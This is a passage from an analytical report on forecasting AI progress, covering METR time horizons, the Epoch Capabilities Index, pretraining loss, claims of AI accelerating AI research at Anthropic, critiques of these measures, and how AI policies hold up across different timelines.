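Each technology adds nearly 1 to this sum while it is young and nearly 0 once it has matured. With a fixed set of technologies, growth on a logarithmic chart can therefore only slow down. It speeds up only when developers add a new technology, as they did with reasoning. Extending METR's straight line thus assumes that new breakthroughs will keep arriving on time. Ge and colleagues think this might happen, and they offer their model as a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast.

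The fit to past data can't decide between the two views. An S-curve with ceiling γ is

h = γ eˣ/(1 + eˣ),

and while eˣ is small this is almost exactly the exponential γeˣ. The exponential is higher by a factor of 1 + eˣ, which is only 1.11 when the S-curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling. Even at the inflection point the factor is just 2, and METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 covers a factor of 12.

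Ge and colleagues' simple S-curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340, but they fitted it to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its line to their logarithms. Suppose a curve misses a 3-hour horizon by 10%, or 18 minutes, and estimates a 5-minute horizon as 10 minutes. The first error counts 13 times as much as the second in squared minutes, but the second counts about 50 times as much as the first in squared logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that their two-part model also has more parameters.

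Later data are a better test, and they contradict the simple S-curve. The ceiling of such a curve is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve passing through that value could not exceed about four and a half hours. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released four days before the date on the paper, and even the low end of its range, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling. METR had enlarged its set of tasks in the meantime, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

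The two-part model is harder to judge because it departs from the exponential in July 2026, when the leading models were already beyond what METR's tasks could measure reliably. On the ECI, no model released between Claude Fable 5 in June and mid-August set a new record. This nine-week gap is weak evidence of a plateau, since the index went almost 15 weeks without a record in early 2025. Evidence from models that Anthropic had not yet released suggests the opposite of a plateau.

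### Signs of a second break in 2026

That evidence comes from METR's visit to Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used Anthropic's own version of the ECI and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that the company completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was about 1.7 without the newest internal models.

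Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers that figure very uncertain. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current growth look faster by comparison, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements. Some acceleration still seems likely, since even the bottom of the range is 1.5.

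A different measure changed more sharply. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, partly to propose it as a basis for limits on development. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. The loss on N tokens of unseen text is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ,

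where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, which corresponds to a typical probability of 40%. A loss of about 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, corresponds to 47%.

METR calculated from these data, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Scaling laws, the usual rules relating loss to computing power, would lead one to expect a slowdown. They have the form

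L = E + A C^(−a),

where C is training compute, E the lowest possible loss, and A and a are constants. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining gap above E, so the improvements should get smaller.

The factor of seven is large partly because the earlier decline was so slow. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. He also mentions a suspicion that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, which he doubts, and a concern about a change in how the models divide text into tokens. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. The acceleration is therefore weaker evidence that AI is speeding up AI research than it first appears.

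Loss is also a poor guide to when the first break occurred. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, compared loss with Anthropic's capability index in a reply to OpenAI, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, but their index scores were 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, yet scored only 137. Anyone who tracked only pretraining loss would have seen almost no change during the years when reasoning models greatly raised benchmark scores.

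Google DeepMind reported steadier progress in October 2026. It said its internal capability index had risen at a constant rate and that it saw no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The companies' accounts therefore differ less than they did in October, but the three still have no common measure.

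Growth in new computing power, one of the main inputs to AI progress, has slowed. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, and Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A projection based on chips alone would have missed the speed-up. But total capacity is still growing quickly, so the slowdown may not have had its full effect yet.

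### Why the trend might speed up or slow down

The main argument for further acceleration is that AI now helps to build better AI, which then helps more. The size of this effect depends on how far research is limited by staff and how far by computing power. In spring 2026, Todd used an estimate that AI made Anthropic's researchers 1.6 times as productive, and reckoned that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. If speed s depends on productivity p through

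s = p^β,

his two figures imply a β of about 0.39. A fourfold gain in productivity then makes progress 1.7 times as fast. That is consistent with Anthropic's view that a fourfold gain would less than double the pace, and it matches the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's report. By October, staff using the best internal model estimated that they were 12 times as productive, which would give 2.6. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, because people gave them quickly in informal polls.

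In the spring, Todd thought AI help was too small to explain the apparent jump at Claude Mythos. He preferred to explain it by chance and an unusually large training run. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also suggested that extra compute might have produced a temporary jump. METR's findings suggest that AI help mattered more than Todd thought, although METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

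The clearest argument for a slowdown is financial. Todd notes that the price of computing has historically fallen by about 30% a year. At that rate, increasing computing power 2.5-fold each year requires spending to grow by a factor of 2.5 × 0.7 = 1.75 a year, or about 9 over four years. A sixfold yearly increase would require spending to grow by a factor of more than 300 over the same period. No industry could keep that up for long, so the slower growth since 2023 is unsurprising. Prices may also stop falling, as they rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote.

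Electricity is a related limit, because power plants and grid connections take years to build. Data could be another. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would hold Anthropic back significantly in the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and was not confident in this conclusion.

Some people have also worried that recent gains came from letting models work longer on each task, at a cost that can't keep rising. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes this. A reader's comment on it suggests checking whether the cost of running a model on METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon does. If so, the gains are getting more expensive relative to the human work they could replace.

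A trend can also slow because people decide to slow it. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported. A curve fitted to earlier data could not have predicted these decisions.

For 2027, these arguments support giving more weight to a faster line than to a slower one, because AI already helps a great deal at one leading company and nobody has identified a limit that will take effect within a year. By 2030 the cost of computing matters much more, so the case for a slower line is stronger.

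### Jumps in older technologies

History provides a rough base rate for very large breaks. *Discontinuous progress in history* (AI Impacts, 2020) examined nearly 40 technological trends for sudden jumps, measuring each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It found ten events that clearly jumped more than a century ahead in at least one trend. They included the first nuclear weapons, which released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, and the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic.

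If the 40 trends covered an average of a century each, ten jumps would work out to one per trend every 400 years. The true rate for a typical technology is probably lower, because the group looked for cases where people suspected a jump. Planners therefore have little reason to expect a jump of this size in any particular year.

The survey is less helpful about the breaks that matter for a testing budget. At 14 points a year, a jump equal to six months' progress adds 7 points to the ECI, which corresponds to more than one doubling of the time horizon. AI Impacts would not have counted a jump that small among its ten large cases. It also looked for sudden jumps in level, whereas the 2024 break was mostly a change in slope. The level rose by about 5 points when reasoning models appeared, but by June 2026 the two trend lines were 18 points apart.

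### The delay before a break shows

Changes in slope are hard to see at first because their effects build up slowly. Epoch AI publishes a 90% range for the next record-setting model on the ECI. On 9 June 2026, the trend line stood at 162, with a range of 159 to 167. Suppose the pace changed that day and a new model was always exactly on the new path. The table gives the date when that path would leave the published range.

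| Change on 9 June 2026 | New pace, points a year | Leaves the 90% range | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stops | 0 | Early September | 3 months |
| Pace halves | 7 | Mid-December | 6 months |
| Pace doubles | 28 | Mid-November | 5 months |

By the time the index, rising at the doubled pace, leaves the range, it is 6 points above the old line. Every 5 points doubles the time horizon, so the horizon is then 2.3 times as long as the testing body planned for.

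Real delays would be longer because new records have come about every 53 days on average, individual models scatter around the trend line, and testing takes time. Companies also use models internally before releasing them, so a break would appear in public scores even later. METR (2026) similarly calls capability trends a lagging measure of acceleration, because the gain shows only once someone has built the model.

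Earlier signs exist, but they tend to overstate progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. People's impressions can mislead too. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 marked an inflection point, because small improvements had suddenly opened up many harder coding problems. On the ECI, GPT-5.2 was slightly below the trend line and Opus 4.5 about 4 points below. Willison may well have been right about how useful the models were, but a steady trend can produce the same experience when it crosses a threshold.

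It also takes more than one model to tell a jump in level from a change in slope. On Anthropic's index, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two, which put it four months ahead of the trend. If an unusually large training run was the cause, later models would stay about four months ahead or fall back towards the trend, whereas if the slope had changed, the lead would keep growing.

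### Allowing for a break

Planners can't remove this delay, but they can limit the harm it does, for example by fitting the trend over several time windows and comparing the slopes. For the record-setting reasoning models, the slope is 13 points a year in the data up to the end of 2025 and 17 across the last five records, from December 2025 to June 2026. That increase is modest and far from a doubling, so the evidence for a sharp acceleration still depends on Anthropic's internal models.

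A plan can also include three trend lines. The table below uses the two slopes that Epoch AI found and a third at twice the current pace. It converts points into time horizons at roughly 5 points per doubling.

| Line | Points a year | Growth in time horizon after 1 year | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 6 | 2.3-fold | 28-fold |
| Steady | 14 | 7-fold | 2,400-fold |
| Faster | 28 | 49-fold | 5.5 million-fold |

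After one year the fastest and slowest lines differ by a factor of 21, and after four years by a factor of about 200,000. The testing body can prepare for the whole one-year range, for example by writing some tasks much longer than it expects to need. No budget can cover the four-year range, so it makes more sense to commit money for about a year at a time and then project again.

The planner also has to weight the lines. A reasonable choice for the next year might be 60% for the steady line, 30% for the faster one and 10% for the slower one, with less on the steady line for later years. These weights are a judgement. Reporting the three results is better than reporting their average, because the average growth after one year is about 19-fold, which is far from all three results and comes mostly from the fastest line.

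The planner should also write down in advance what would count as a break. In spring 2026 Todd named several indicators to watch over the following three months, including Anthropic's revenue, the price of computing, and whether the next one or two big releases would be above trend on the ECI. But "above trend" is too easy to satisfy. If models scatter evenly around an unchanged line, two in a row will land above it a quarter of the time. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 both beat a line fitted to the reasoning records of 2024 and 2025, by 2.7 and 1.8 points, which is within ordinary scatter.

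A stricter rule would require two record-setting models in a row above the 90% range. If their errors were independent, a false alarm would occur in about one in 400 pairs. Both scores use the same benchmarks, so the errors are probably related and false alarms would be somewhat more common. The stricter rule also takes longer to satisfy. If reacting late would hurt a testing body more than a false alarm, it could start cheap preparations, such as writing longer tasks, after one model scores above the range, and wait for the second before hiring permanent staff.

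The rule must also name the version of the index. Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index in November 2026, so a planner comparing a new score with the old trend line might mistake a change of method for a change in progress. Scoring the same older models under both versions would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

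## Whether the projected measures track effects in the world

A planner can project a trend correctly and notice every break in it, yet still learn little if the trend measures the wrong thing. Most of the debate about this concerns METR's time horizon. Some critics doubt that METR has measured the horizon's growth rate well, while others accept the growth rate but deny that a two-hour horizon means AI can do two hours of somebody's job.

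### The growth rate and the level

METR's estimated growth rate is robust to uncertainty in its human task times. METR treats these times as exact, although only a few people tried each task, some of them failed, and some of the times are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), carried this uncertainty through to the final results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

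The horizons themselves were much less certain. Their error ranges widened by 14%, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3.

Errors like this don't change the growth rate because they affect all tasks equally. If every true time is 2.3 times the recorded one, the whole line on METR's chart moves up with the same slope. With a doubling time of 131 days, that shifts every projected date by about five months.

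An error that grew with the length of the task would change the slope. METR may have given its longest tasks to its most skilled testers, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short. If the recorded time is proportional to h^0.9, where h is the time an ordinary tester would need, a recorded doubling time of 131 days would really be 118 days. ErnestScribbler could not test for this error and has asked METR for the data.

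In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian question a different assumption, that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its human length doubles. They replaced METR's formula with

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t),

where p is the chance of success, t the human time, α the AI system's ability, β a constant and f a curve whose shape they estimated from the data. The curve turned out to be nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore far easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

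The new curve mostly changes the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted ability α directly, on a suitable scale, it matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. So METR's chart seems to be a good record of growing ability at software tasks, even where the hours on its axis are misleading.

Those hours matter for a projection to 2030. The longest tasks in the data took people about 30 hours, and nobody knows the shape of f beyond that. Another flat stretch would make horizons rise quickly with little gain in ability, and a steep one would slow their rise. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, also found that four reasonable models fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts.

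### Running out of hard tasks

Lee uses MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to show how benchmark scores level off. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, but since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores can hardly rise further. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that a harder test with a new scale then replaces the old one, which leaves no long trend line to extend.

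METR's tasks range from a few seconds to many hours, so very different models fit on one scale. When the hard tasks run out, the horizon doesn't level off as a test score does. Its error range widens instead. To see why, take METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1 in natural logarithms. An agent with a horizon of H hours then succeeds at a task of h hours with probability

H/(H + h).

A model should complete 5 out of ten 16-hour tasks if its horizon is 16 hours, 6.7 if it is 32, 8 if it is 64 and 8.9 if it is 128. Doubling the horizon from 64 to 128 hours adds less than one success, so a single lucky attempt or faulty task can change the result more than a real doubling would. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which he put at about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

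The longer tasks that METR added in January 2026 narrowed the range for Claude Opus 4.5, lowering its top from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for the month it takes.

Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the existing tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement if one requires success 80% or 95% of the time. This would be an easy solution if METR estimated those horizons separately, but METR reads them off the same curve as the 50% horizon. If that curve has slope b, the 50% horizon is 4^(1/b) times the 80% horizon, a factor of 4 for b = 1 and about 10 for b = 0.6.

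METR describes its 80% horizon as something of an afterthought and warns that it can fall when a model does better on very long tasks, because that flattens the curve. Moss thinks the 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. A few faulty tasks, like the bad questions in MMLU, could determine the 95% horizon.

### Tidy tasks and few human testers

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. METR's tasks are much tidier than real work, as METR acknowledges in its paper. A program marks the answers, the agent works alone, a single mistake rarely causes failure, and little changes unless the agent changes it. METR rated its tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, and no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half.

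Those results are from early 2025, and today's models would probably do better. The low scores are good evidence that the hours on the chart overstate what AI can do on messy work, but they don't show that AI is improving more slowly at such work.

Automatic marking also misses faults that matter to users. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that project maintainers rejected half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor code or broken conventions. If they did so at every task length, a measured success rate of 50% would mean that only 25% of the work was usable. Agents could not exceed 50% even on the shortest tasks, but the growth rate would stay the same.

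METR included some tasks that need judgement in its November update. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. That is a problem for a public testing body that hopes to have AI write its tests. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Witkin is even more critical of the human completion times. METR had 286 successful attempts at 97 of its main tasks, or about three per task, mostly by people from its staff's professional networks. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis addresses part of this criticism, since small samples barely affect the trend's growth rate and a bias shared by all the testers shifts only its level.

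Witkin also objects that METR paid testers by the hour, which rewarded slowness. But METR gave the fastest successful tester a bonus equal to the full hourly rate times the task's average time. On a task that averaged four hours, that bonus was four times what a tester would earn by working an extra hour.

His point about public solutions is more serious. About a third of the tasks in the collection METR drew on have solutions online, and if newer models have memorised more of those solutions than older models have, the slope is too steep.

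An older objection is that the time a task takes people is a strange measure of its difficulty for a machine. Marcus calls it a flawed premise in *The latest AI scaling graph*. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts AI success well overall on METR's software tasks. But they also cite a METR study in which it predicted success poorly on video-understanding tasks, and another group's study with a similar result for a broad range of paid work. A planner concerned with hospitals or banks shouldn't assume that the software horizon applies there.

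Other critics think METR's horizons are too short. People, like AI, fail more often at longer tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest task at which AI is more reliable than people. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. The trend suggested that AI would reach human-level reliability in about 2026 or 2027.

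Some of that speed comes from the method. If the log-odds of success are a − b log t for AI and a′ − b′ log t for people, the two lines cross where

log t = (a − a′)/(b − b′).

As the slopes b and b′ get closer, the denominator approaches zero, so a tiny improvement in AI can make the horizon many times longer.

METR's staff share some of the critics' concerns. Derek Thompson reports that Sydney Von Arx, a METR researcher, complained of people "reading too much into the graph". In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget in dollars at which people become more cost-effective than an AI agent.

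METR tried the expenditure horizon measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. After more than $10,000 of spending, the agents' expenditure horizons were between zero and $3,000. The best agents made real improvements, but they were small compared with all the human work on the problem.

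### Work inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares projected time horizons with the work AI agents do for AI companies' own researchers. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The projected horizons are 33 and 41 times as long.

Naam projected those horizons using the rule of thumb that 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index double the 80% horizon; METR did not measure them. His ratios imply horizons of about 9 hours for the comparison with OpenAI and 6 hours for Google. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart was about 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using the 4-hour figure instead lowers the ratios to 15 and 27, although it probably understates what newer models can do.

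The observed figures are uncertain too. Naam raised OpenAI's figures to account for faulty tools and for researchers giving agents unclear or impossible tasks, which makes his ratio smaller. Google published data for only one period.

The human times may also be for people with different levels of expertise. METR's are for a skilled newcomer, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' estimates are for such experts, this could explain up to a tenfold gap. Dividing by ten leaves ratios of 3.3 and 4.1, or about seven to nine months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. Naam is right that even this most generous adjustment doesn't close the gap.

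Naam also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. His comparison is based on OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), which gives success rates for two ranges of task length. The last two rows of the table come from drawing a logistic curve through those rates, with each plotted at the middle of its range, at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

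| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 80% success, the horizon grew as slowly as Naam says, but at 50% it doubled about as fast as METR's chart would suggest. The agents improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve and slowed the growth of the 80% horizon. Both 80% figures also lie far outside the data, because all four success rates are below 50%. OpenAI's data therefore support Naam's claim that the horizon is much shorter in real work, but they are weak evidence that progress there is slower.

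The choice of tasks could also hide progress. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the agents improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. With equal numbers of both tasks, the overall success rate would be 52%. If three-quarters of the tasks were code, it would be about 39%, with no change in the agents.

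In September, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in its first *Research acceleration* post (2026). It could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with Naam's figure of 16 minutes, because the announcement describes tasks the system can do under human direction, while Naam's figure is for tasks it completes alone four times out of five.

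### How the choice of series changes the date

In 2025 Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that people who expected AI to automate most work within a few years had not shown which trend they were extending. No benchmark measures the ability to replace remote workers. Extending the trend in workers' share of American income would put full automation a century or more away.

Erdil preferred revenue, and chose Nvidia's because the chip maker sells to most of the industry. He estimated that people around the world earn about $20 trillion a year from jobs they could do remotely, and asked when Nvidia's revenue would reach that level. At a constant growth rate, it would take seven or eight years. But he expected the growth rate to fall by about 30% with each doubling, because growth this fast usually slows down. If reaching $20 trillion takes seven doublings and the first takes a year,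 the slowdown lengthens the total from seven years to 26. His median estimate of the time until remote work is fully automated was about 20 years.

The table compares the dates that different series imply. The rows without Erdil's name are calculated from figures for METR, OpenAI and AI companies' revenue. That revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, to $30.4 billion at the end of 2025.

| Series and assumption | Event | Date |
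|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon, doubling every 131 days | AI completes 160-hour tasks | Autumn 2027 |
| OpenAI's internal tasks at 50% success | Same | Spring 2029 |
| OpenAI's internal tasks at 80% success | Same | About 2041 |
| Revenue of three AI companies, growing 4.8-fold a year | $20 trillion a year | Early 2030 |
| Nvidia's revenue, constant growth rate (Erdil) | Same | 2032 or 2033 |
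| Erdil's median, allowing for a slowdown | AI can do all remote work | Mid-2040s |
| Nvidia's revenue, adding $20 billion a year each quarter (Erdil) | $20 trillion a year | About 2275 |

Some of the spread comes from comparing different events. AI could complete month-long software tasks years before it could replace every remote worker. Much of Erdil's case is that the remaining work is harder than benchmarks suggest, because real jobs involve many details that tests leave out. He also expects AI to become slower and more expensive as tasks get longer and involve more than text. But even rows for the same event differ by more than a decade, or by centuries if growth is linear.

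Revenue is an imperfect measure too. Nvidia's sales measure what buyers spend on chips, which could be far more or less than the value of the work the chips do. The $20 trillion threshold also assumes that AI costs as much as the people it replaces. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the price, the threshold would be $2 trillion, and revenue that doubled every year would reach it more than three years sooner.

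AI companies' revenue growth did not slow in 2025, but one fast year doesn't refute Erdil's case for a slowdown. His precedent is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s before growth slowed tenfold.

### Choosing a series

The most important consideration in choosing a series is how directly it measures what the decision depends on. A labour ministry preparing for unemployment should probably watch revenue and wages, while a testing body deciding how long to make its tests would learn more from METR's time horizon.

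The success rate should also fit the decision. An attacker can use an AI system that fails half the time by trying again, so a testing body looking for dangerous abilities should use the horizon at a 50% success rate or lower. If it wants agents to do its own work unsupervised, it needs a success rate of 80% or more. Retrying helps less than it would if attempts were independent, though. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI system's repeated attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected from independent attempts.

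A series also needs room to grow. If its longest task takes L hours, the current horizon is H and the doubling time is T, the horizon reaches the longest task after

T × log₂(L/H).

If the longest tasks in a test suite take 30 hours, a 12-hour time horizon that doubles every 131 days will reach that length in less than six months. Adding 160-hour tasks extends this to about 16 months, but measurements become unreliable well before the horizon reaches the longest tasks. METR's expenditure horizon also has a limit, because it is undefined once agents beat people at every budget.

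Once a measure is famous, companies try to score well on it. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time horizons. METR wants problems that models have not been trained on, but it could not find out whether either company had trained on its speed contest. Secret tasks are safer, but they tend to be tidy ones that a program can mark, and METR warns that simplifying a problem to make it measurable can exaggerate how useful agents are. Revenue is harder to inflate because customers have to pay, although companies can choose how to annualize it.

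Finally, a planner should check whether independent series agree. OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, close to Epoch AI's own estimate of 14, but these are two versions of one index, so comparing the index with real work is more informative. If horizons double with every 5 points, OpenAI's figure implies a doubling every 3.7 months, somewhat faster than the 5 months calculated from OpenAI's internal tasks.

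A testing body could build another series from its own work. It would give each new model the same old assignments, and staff would judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Fixed assignments would avoid the changing mix of tasks that complicates OpenAI's data. If METR's horizon kept doubling while the success rate on these assignments stayed low, the testing body would still need to budget for longer tests, but it should not count on agents to replace its staff.

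## Which AI policies hold up across futures, and at what cost

Besides choosing whether to fund a testing body, officials have to make decisions about security, jobs and limits on AI development without knowing how fast AI will improve. People disagree about whether searching for robust policies gives officials useful guidance or just a list of modest measures that nobody objects to.

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Some are worth having whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from a technology quite unlike today's. For governments, these policies are to develop technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking trends in capability, and international forums. They build up institutions and don't depend on a particular technology, so they would keep their value if developers started to build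 AI differently.

Other policies make sense only on some timelines. Imposing strict safety requirements in the next few years assumes that powerful AI is coming soon, while waiting to see what happens to jobs assumes that it is not. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state these assumptions openly and revisit them as evidence comes in.

They also match each kind of policy to a kind of evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI systems have been shown to do and assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for research and infrastructure should continue whatever the forecasts show, because stopping and restarting long programmes is expensive. Payments to displaced workers can wait until effects on jobs and wages have been measured, but governments need years to pass the laws and set up the retraining and insurance schemes, so they have to start that work before many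 people lose their jobs.

### The cost of preparing too early

A common argument for acting now is that preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, developers may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, the government will only have hired experts and built test facilities earlier than it had to.

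The argument is easier to judge as a calculation. A policy is worth its cost C if

p × r × L > C,

where p is the chance of a disaster, L the loss it would cause and r the fraction of the expected loss that the policy prevents. With an invented 5% chance of a $500 billion loss, a testing body that costs $200 million is worthwhile if it prevents more than 0.8% of the expected loss.

That is a low bar, and Sarma and colleagues see the danger that someone can defend almost any safety spending by pointing to a large enough catastrophe. The size of the catastrophe also doesn't show how much of it a particular policy would prevent.

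They also list costs that are easy to overlook. Large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules more easily than startups can. Badly designed rules may block defensive uses of AI or discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. If these hidden costs came to $5 billion in the example, the policy would have to prevent about 21% of the expected loss. Most of these costs come from regulation, not hiring experts, so the argument from unequal costs supports public testing much better than it supports strict rules.

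### Resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach robust policies from a different starting point. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being a separate, superintelligent species.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a government can't rely on making every model safe or on keeping models away from people who would misuse them. They recommend a broad portfolio of defences, of which alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) is only one.

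They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover when prevention fails, the most neglected part. For example, a hospital is more resilient if it keeps backups that an attacker can't reach. Such measures are attractive under deep uncertainty because they work regardless of which model an attacker uses or when it was released.

However, resilience depends on the same slow organizations that Kapoor and colleagues expect to delay AI's effects. A hospital that takes four years to adopt a useful AI tool may take just as long to replace its insecure software, while a criminal can switch to a new model in an afternoon. Kapoor and colleagues want serious institutional reform, but that also takes time. Their evidence that AI is still weak at open-ended work includes an early test in which expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by AI agents. This evidence is some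 reason to expect more time, though METR's findings at Anthropic are a reason to expect less.

### Simulating AI policy

Although Robust Decision Making comes from RAND, Sarma and colleagues classified their policies by argument rather than by simulation. Nobody appears to have published a full Robust Decision Making study of AI policy.

Some people in AI governance have proposed using a computer model to represent companies, governments and other groups, each with its own aims and ways of responding to the others. Analysts would vary the pace of AI progress, the supply of chips, relations between China and the United States and many other factors over tens of thousands of runs. They would then look for what the failures have in common.

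Earlier studies of AI scenarios were limited by the lack of such a model. The research group Convergence Analysis describes one by Hua and Belfield, who asked how well European competition law would work as AI develops. Their five factors combine into 486 futures, too many to go through by hand, so they assessed the law against each factor separately. This approach misses effects that appear only when factors combine. For example, whether rapid progress is welcome or disastrous might depend on how easy AI systems are to control.

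Kilian and colleagues used 14 factors, which gave 15,116,544 possible futures. They surveyed experts and used a computer to find four scenarios that captured the main clusters of answers. Four scenarios are a manageable number, but they are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts.

If each future took a thousandth of a second to simulate, one computer could run all 15 million in a little over four hours. Deciding what rules the simulation should follow is harder. Sarma and colleagues point out that no model with validated parameters yet links AI's technical abilities to its effects on society. Analysts could vary the disputed relationships as well as the inputs, which would probably reveal some unexpected ways for a policy to fail. But the share of runs in which a policy succeeded would mean very little. If several think tanks used the same model, they would share its mistakes and might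 all be unprepared for the same event.

### Three policies in three futures

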